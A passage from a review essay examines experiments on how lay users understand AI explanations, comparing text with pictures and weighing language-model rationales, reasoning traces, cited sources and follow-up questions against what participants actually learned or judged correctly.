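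All 124 participants had passed a tutorial on such networks. About a quarter saw only the plain diagram. The others also saw sentences describing each route, coloured and animated arrows showing the same thing, or both. The table gives the odds of a right answer as a multiple of the odds with the plain diagram. If someone would be right half the time with the plain diagram, an odds ratio of 4 means she would be right 80% of the time.

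| Question | Words | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does one observation change the probability? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How does one observation alter the effect of another? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| By which route does an observation have its effect? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

Every kind of help was much better than none, but the differences between words and pictures could all be due to chance. Words and pictures together clearly beat pictures alone on the first question. Nyberg and colleagues also report that the combination beat words alone on the third, but the *p*-value in their appendix is 0.075, so that result is borderline.

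The pictures did fairly well given that the questions were in words, which the researchers acknowledge could favour the written version. The people assigned pictures had also scored lower on a test of spatial reasoning, though adjusting for this didn't change the conclusions.

### When people preferred the picture

Pictures did better than text in a recommender for students. In *Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026), 54 people marked the concepts they hadn't understood in a course document, and the system suggested videos about those concepts. Everyone tried two versions, one that explained the suggestions with coloured bands, word clouds and bar charts, and one that gave the same information in text.

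Forty-six of the 54 participants preferred the visual version. They also gave it higher scores for trust (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and satisfaction (4.21 against 4.01 out of 5). Their ratings of their own control and the system's transparency did not differ significantly between the versions.

The text was a weak comparison, though, because it didn't read like an explanation one person would give another. To keep the content equal, the researchers had converted the pictures item by item, so the detailed explanation was a list of phrases, each followed by its percentage similarity to up to five concepts. Users of the text version also had to press a button to see how well a video matched their concepts, while the coloured bands showed this at once. The result is good evidence that colours are quicker to scan than a page of percentages, but a single sentence, such as "This video covers two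 of the three concepts you marked", might have done as well.

Ain and colleagues conclude that the pictures led to more appropriate trust, and they cite Yang and colleagues' definition of the term. Ain and colleagues' experiment can't support this conclusion because they used a questionnaire and interviews and didn't count good and bad decisions.

### Adding one to the other

If some people like pictures and text is sometimes clearer, showing both seems sensible. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tried this in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, with 262 people and an app for chronic pain. A user described a recent flare-up, and the app recommended an exercise. The picture showed which themes the app had found in the user's answers, such as fear or frustration, while the text explained that negative emotions make pain feel worse and that mindfulness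 can help.

Participants saw either the picture or the text, and then a version with the other one added. They strongly preferred the combination, yet their ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction hardly differed between versions. Only their ratings of usefulness did. Participants always saw the combination second, after they had used the app once, so some of the preference may come from familiarity.

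Adding text to the picture helped more than adding the picture to the text, because the text gave a reason that the picture lacked. A user who learns only that the app detected her fear still doesn't know why it recommends a breathing exercise.

Adding pictures can also make an explanation less effective. *Is explanation the cure?* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with an entertainment recommender. The best explanations combined a general account of how the system worked with a particular fact, such as that a science-fiction film was a 75% fit with the user's profile. As plain text, they led to better understanding and slightly more trust, but the gain in trust disappeared when Wang added illustrations. Eye-tracking showed that people spent about as long on the illustrated explanations as on the plain ones, so the pictures didn't increase their attention either.

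Each of Nyberg and colleagues' animated arrows traced the route that a sentence was describing. Wang explains the result by arguing that an illustration that only decorates a sentence gives the reader one more thing to work out. This explanation fits both experiments, although the eye-tracking doesn't confirm it directly.

### Four different questions

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from treating results on different measures as answers to the same question. The table shows which version did better on each measure, with a dash where the researchers did not compare them.

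| Task | Preference | Felt understanding or satisfaction | Tested understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and sleep apps | – | Text | Text | – |
| Cancer risk, general public, same numbers | – | Text | – | No clear difference |
| Bayesian networks | – | – | No clear difference | – |
| Course videos | Pictures | Pictures (satisfaction) | – | Pictures |
| Chronic pain app | Combination | No clear difference | – | No clear difference |
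| Entertainment recommender | – | Text | Text | Text |

The results for the course videos and the weather app mostly do not conflict, because the people who preferred pictures were not tested on their understanding, and those who were tested did at least as well with words as with pictures. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert had found both the preference for pictures and this test result in one experiment. No experiment in the table found that lay users did better on tests of understanding with pictures alone than with text, but only three tested this, and at least two of those used written questions.

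The studies still disagree about satisfaction. People rated two sentences above a graph in one study and colours above text in another. The most likely reason is that some formats take more effort to interpret. A shaded band takes more work than a statement about degrees, and a list of percentages takes more work than a coloured stripe. People seem happier with whichever version lets them find the main point sooner, though it may not necessarily leave them better informed.

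The findings on trust are even less consistent. Trust was higher with pictures in the course-video study and higher with plain text in Wang's experiment, while the cancer study found no clear difference. Ain and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Kouki and colleagues found text more persuasive than pictures. None of these studies checked whether people trusted the right outputs, so it isn't obvious which result a designer should want.

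In medicine, too, how easy people find an explanation is a poor measure of how well they understand it. Rago and colleagues cite research by Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how much it influenced what they did.

### Choosing a form for the job

Photographs of leaves worked well for Yang and colleagues, whose task was about shape. A botanist can describe a leaf's outline as "doubly serrate with an oblique base", but an untrained person learns more from seeing the leaf. Charts of the same leaves worked less well than the photographs. A picture helps when readers need to compare things they can see, but if it represents something invisible, such as a probability or an average over combinations, they first have to learn what its marks mean.

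Words express conditions and exceptions more easily than pictures do. A bank that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 could tell her in one sentence that £45,000 would have been enough, provided her debts stayed the same. A bar chart could show that her income and debts both counted against her, but it could not easily show the income threshold or the condition about her debts.

Pictures are sometimes clearer than words. Clancey's graph of MYCIN's protein rule, for instance, was much easier to follow than the printed version. A sentence can state one condition well, but a graph is probably better for showing a pattern in twenty numbers, as long as the reader knows how to read it.

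### Can lay users follow rules after all?

If lay users do reasonably well with words, they might also have coped with the general rules that designers replaced with facts about single cases. Wang's experiment comes closest to testing this, because it varied the content of the explanations but not their form. Some people read a general account of how the recommender worked, and others read why it had suggested one item. Neither group understood the system better than the other, and people who got both explanations did best.

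This evidence is indirect, because a general account of a recommender isn't quite an if-then rule. But it fits Lim and colleagues' finding that people with no special training could learn from short, familiar conditions, and the result from the weather app, where the most useful explanation was a general sentence about how far forecasts can be off.

Applying a rule to a new case is harder. Some questions in Nyberg and colleagues' experiment asked participants to combine what they had learned about the sunscreen with the rest of the diagram and work out what it would mean if the person had also eaten a certain ice cream. Beach visitors were more likely to have eaten it, so this should have raised the probability of a beach visit. None of the explanations, whether in words, pictures or both, clearly helped with these questions.

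Some lay users may get little from an explanation in any form. In a second experiment, with a news recommender, Wang gave people text that combined general and particular information. Understanding of the system improved on average, mostly because people who already had more knowledge and skill with AI understood it better afterwards. Those with less generally did not improve.

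## 2023 to 2026: language models explain in fluent prose and cite evidence

Until recently, developers had to build a way for each system to explain its decisions. MYCIN's programmers wrote templates that turned its rules into English, and Grad-CAM's developers wrote code that coloured regions of a photograph. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't need this extra work because they already produce text. They can answer a question and then write an explanation in ordinary language, for a physician or for a child.

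Language models bring explanations back from pictures to words. They also make the distinction between rules and facts less clear, because a chatbot may give a general rule, a fact about the case or both, depending on what the user asks.

### A rationale, a trace or a source

Suppose the woman with the mole sends her photograph to a chatbot, which advises her to see a doctor. The chatbot may add a rationale, a few sentences that give a reason, such as the mole's ragged border. She may also be able to open a reasoning trace, the text that some models generate before they answer. It might run for several pages, alternating between the border and the poor lighting. Or the chatbot may quote a health service's web page that lists ragged borders among the warning signs, and link to it.

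A language model writes its rationale and reasoning trace, but a quotation it cites comes from someone else, and the user can open the page to check whether the sentence is there. She may never see the full trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of it.

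### Why a rationale can be wrong about the model

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, to follow the text so far. When the patient asks why she should see a doctor, the model generates its answer the same way, choosing words that fit her question and its earlier advice. It learned from the many texts about when to worry about a mole, so it will probably give a good reason. But unlike MYCIN, which answered WHY from a record of the rules it had tried, the model doesn't look up what determined its advice. If a ruler in the photograph had affected the advice, the explanation could still mention only the mole's ragged border.

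A trace is more likely to describe the cause of an answer, because the model generates the trace first and then bases the answer on all the text so far. But the trace may omit something that affected the answer or include steps that didn't. Palod and colleagues cite research in which correct traces were only loosely correlated with correct answers.

One experiment suggests that readers can't easily tell which text describes the model. Participants said that 56.5% of the real traces had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 83% of the arguments that a different model had written afterwards. The second model had played no part in producing the answer, so it had no access to the cause.

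Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes between the faithfulness, plausibility and utility of explanations. Faithfulness is another word for fidelity, plausibility is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people, and utility is whether it helps them do what they set out to do. The arguments written afterwards were evidently more plausible than the traces. Their utility depends on whether their readers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

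### Judging answers to exam questions

Palod and colleagues tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but probably too little to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

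There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
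| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted many more of the right ones. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large with the trace as with the two-sided arguments. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, so it comes closest to persuading without informing.

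There is a similar problem with "false trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that explanations increased it, but in their results it was highest (47.3%) for people who saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) for people who saw both sides.

These differences are uncertain. Each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance tests for the comparisons. It is clearer that everyone found the task hard, since even the best groups judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

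This level of skill would be of little use with a more accurate system. People who saw both sides rejected 53% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones. At the same rates, they would reject about five wrong answers and 29 right ones from a system that was right 90 times in 100. They would presumably grow less suspicious as they saw how often the system was right, but would then also catch fewer mistakes.

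Participants had also said how well they knew each problem before they saw the answer. This table gives the percentage of answers they judged correctly:

| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |
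| Full trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |

People who already knew the answer did best without an explanation, though this column probably rests on few judgements because of how the researchers chose their participants. The people in the last column are closest to the position of most lay users. They did no better than guessing without an explanation, and still performed close to chance with a one-sided argument, which is what a chatbot usually gives when someone asks it why.

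People judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace may have served as a warning. A company that made its traces more readable might remove that warning.

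### Documents that users can open

Participants in the exam experiment had only the model's text to check an answer against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones, although people who noticed a contradiction in an explanation relied less on wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

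However, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that participants in that study clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that people were responding to the credibility of the linked sites, which the researchers had vetted. Nobody vets the links in an ordinary chatbot's answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, points to evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support a claim.

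Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting it in the same window as the AI's output. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking sites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, getting half of them wrong, and gave its certainty as a percentage.

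All participants could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. One group saw only the verdict and the model's certainty. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the uncertainty, which described where the documents agreed or conflicted. Participants then had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

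| Written explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Every group used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the differences between the groups could all be due to chance. Of the participants without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The explanations seem to have saved people some reading without making their decisions noticeably worse.

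Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence has powerful effects on decisions, but every group had that access, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. An early trial of the task gives better evidence of the documents' influence. When simply asked whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them pay attention to it.

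People who used the documents more often tended to trust the system less (a correlation of −0.29), and people who used the explanations more often tended to trust it more (0.26). These correlations with questionnaire answers about trust are weak, and they don't show that reading evidence lowers reliance. Distrust may well come first, as it did for the participant who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust and use of the AI's verdicts were positively correlated overall but negatively correlated in each of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile when the groups were so similar. Sun's thesis reports the same correlations, but it reprints this experiment as a chapter and so doesn't independently confirm them.

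### Clues in a quiz question

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and short explanations, before deciding whether to keep or change its own. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A player who always knew which of the two AI systems to believe would have scored 78%, so the teams and AI systems did better together than either could have done alone.

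Gor and colleagues report that quiz teams gave up their own wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific evidence, in this case a clue in the question rather than an outside source. This result concerns underreliance on the machine and doesn't show that such explanations stop people from following its mistakes.

The link between cited clues and teams switching answers is also a correlation. AI systems that cited clues were more likely to be right, so the teams may have switched because they recognised a good answer. The players said an explanation decided the matter in only about 4% of the cases where they revised an answer. They relied far more on their own knowledge and on whether the two AI systems agreed.

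The players were also drawn to things that only looked like evidence. When a team chose between two explanations, the presence of quotation marks predicted its choice with 70% accuracy, but did not reliably indicate whether the answer was right. An understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were better signs of a right answer, but they had little influence on the players.

### Can the user check the answer?

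Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only as far as they let people verify an answer. They compare explanations that do this to what computer scientists call a certificate. For example, colouring the points of a large network in three colours so that no two linked points match may take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link in turn. A highlighted path through a maze is just as easy to check.

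A certificate doesn't have to describe how the solver found the answer, so Fok and Weld regard fidelity as largely irrelevant here. A certificate may also be able to show that a solution exists but not that none does. If the highlighted path runs into a wall, the user knows that the path is wrong, but not whether the maze has another way out.

Most explanations in earlier experiments did not let readers easily verify the program's answer. A program that judges whether a review is favourable may highlight the words that influenced it most, but the reader still has to judge the review. Fok and Weld make an exception for factual questions. If the answer is a date and the explanation quotes a sentence containing it from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer immediately.

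Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tests where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the tests after the results were known, and an explanation may look easier to check once it is known to have helped.

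The newer experiments mostly fit Fok and Weld's account. Quiz players could compare a cited clue with the question, and the fact-checkers could compare a verdict with two short documents. The exam takers could check very little, and they did badly. Their small improvement with traces may be due to chance, or some may have spotted a faulty step in a problem they couldn't have solved. Fok and Weld allow for the second possibility because they treat verification as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation.

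The effect of clickable sources fits less well, because most people seem to have taken the links as a sign of quality without opening them.

The argument also applies only to deciding whether an answer is right. Someone who wants to contest a decision still needs an explanation that is faithful to how the system made it. CK, the woman who could not get a phone contract in Austria, needed to know how the credit agency had reached its result, and independent proof that she could pay €10 a month would not have told her that.

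### Too little time or too little knowledge

Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of advice for designers, recommends Fok and Weld's approach for visual puzzles and factual questions. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with the system's intended users.

*PaperTrail* (2026) shows why testing is necessary. It describes an interface for researchers that links the claims in a language model's answer to evidence in scholarly papers. Twenty-six people used both this interface and an ordinary one. With the linked evidence, they trusted the model less but relied on it about as much. Lack of time may partly explain their continued reliance, since several participants made few edits to the model's text.

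To be worthwhile, checking an answer has to take less effort than doing the task, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes. If a chatbot's summary of a drug's side effects has 12 links and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 24 minutes, and reading the drug's leaflet may be just as quick. The user could check two or three links and learn something about the rest, but only if she picks them herself and the answer's mistakes aren't all in one place.

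More time won't help a user who lacks the relevant knowledge. The woman with the mole can open the health service's page and confirm the quoted rule that ragged borders are a warning sign. But she can't confirm that her mole's border counts as ragged, which is the judgement she needed the chatbot for.

Lay users may also find it hard to judge the source. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources, and participants tried to judge each document's reliability from its format and language. Some gave more credit to documents with numbers in them. For the same reason, users could give too much credit to a chatbot that cites a poor study full of percentages.

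### Asking a follow-up question

A user who doesn't understand a heat map can ask a chatbot to explain it. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested whether this helps, using 120 participants with no experience of research on explanations. They saw five images for which three classifiers gave identical outputs, and chose the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new images. Only the explanations, from LIME or Grad-CAM, differed, so participants had to base their choice on those.

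Half of the participants then discussed an explanation with what they believed was a chatbot. A human expert was typing the answers, which is a common way to test a system before building it. The other half had 15 minutes to read about the explanation on their own. Everyone then took the same test again. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give about 33%.

| | Before | After |
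|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38 | 53 |
| LIME, reading | 37 | 40 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82 | 92 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81 | 79 |

Conversation helped, and it also raised people's trust in the explanation methods. Many of the participants' 397 questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours in a heat map represent. Designers of explanations may not think to include these basics because they have known them for years.

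But the people who talked to an expert also received information that the readers did not, so a good page of answers to common questions might have worked nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues also chose images for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. People who understood the explanations would therefore pick the better classifier, and the test included no bad advice for them to reject.

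A real chatbot may also be a less reliable partner than an expert who knows how LIME works. If the patient asks why it mentioned her mole's border, the model generates another rationale in the same way as the first. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were right. Tone also matters, according to earlier research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), so a user may trust an answer more or less depending on how tentatively it is worded.

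Interaction can still help people who have something to check the replies against. Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table come from experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Bowman and colleagues. In both, people answered multiple-choice questions with an AI that gave interactive explanations, and Fok and Weld classify both as cases where the user could verify the answer.

A second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems. In 31 cases in the quiz tournament, a team had a wrong answer, one AI system agreed with it and the other gave the right one. The teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of those cases.

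Researchers can now study follow-up questions in records of real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* acknowledges that these records show what a user typed next, but usually not what she believed or did afterwards. A patient who stops asking about her mole may have made an appointment or decided not to worry.

Some follow-up questions are probably better than "Why?". She could ask for the arguments against the advice, which would get her something like the two-sided arguments in the exam experiment. She could also ask "Where does it say that?", which can lead her to a page that someone else wrote, as long as she opens it.
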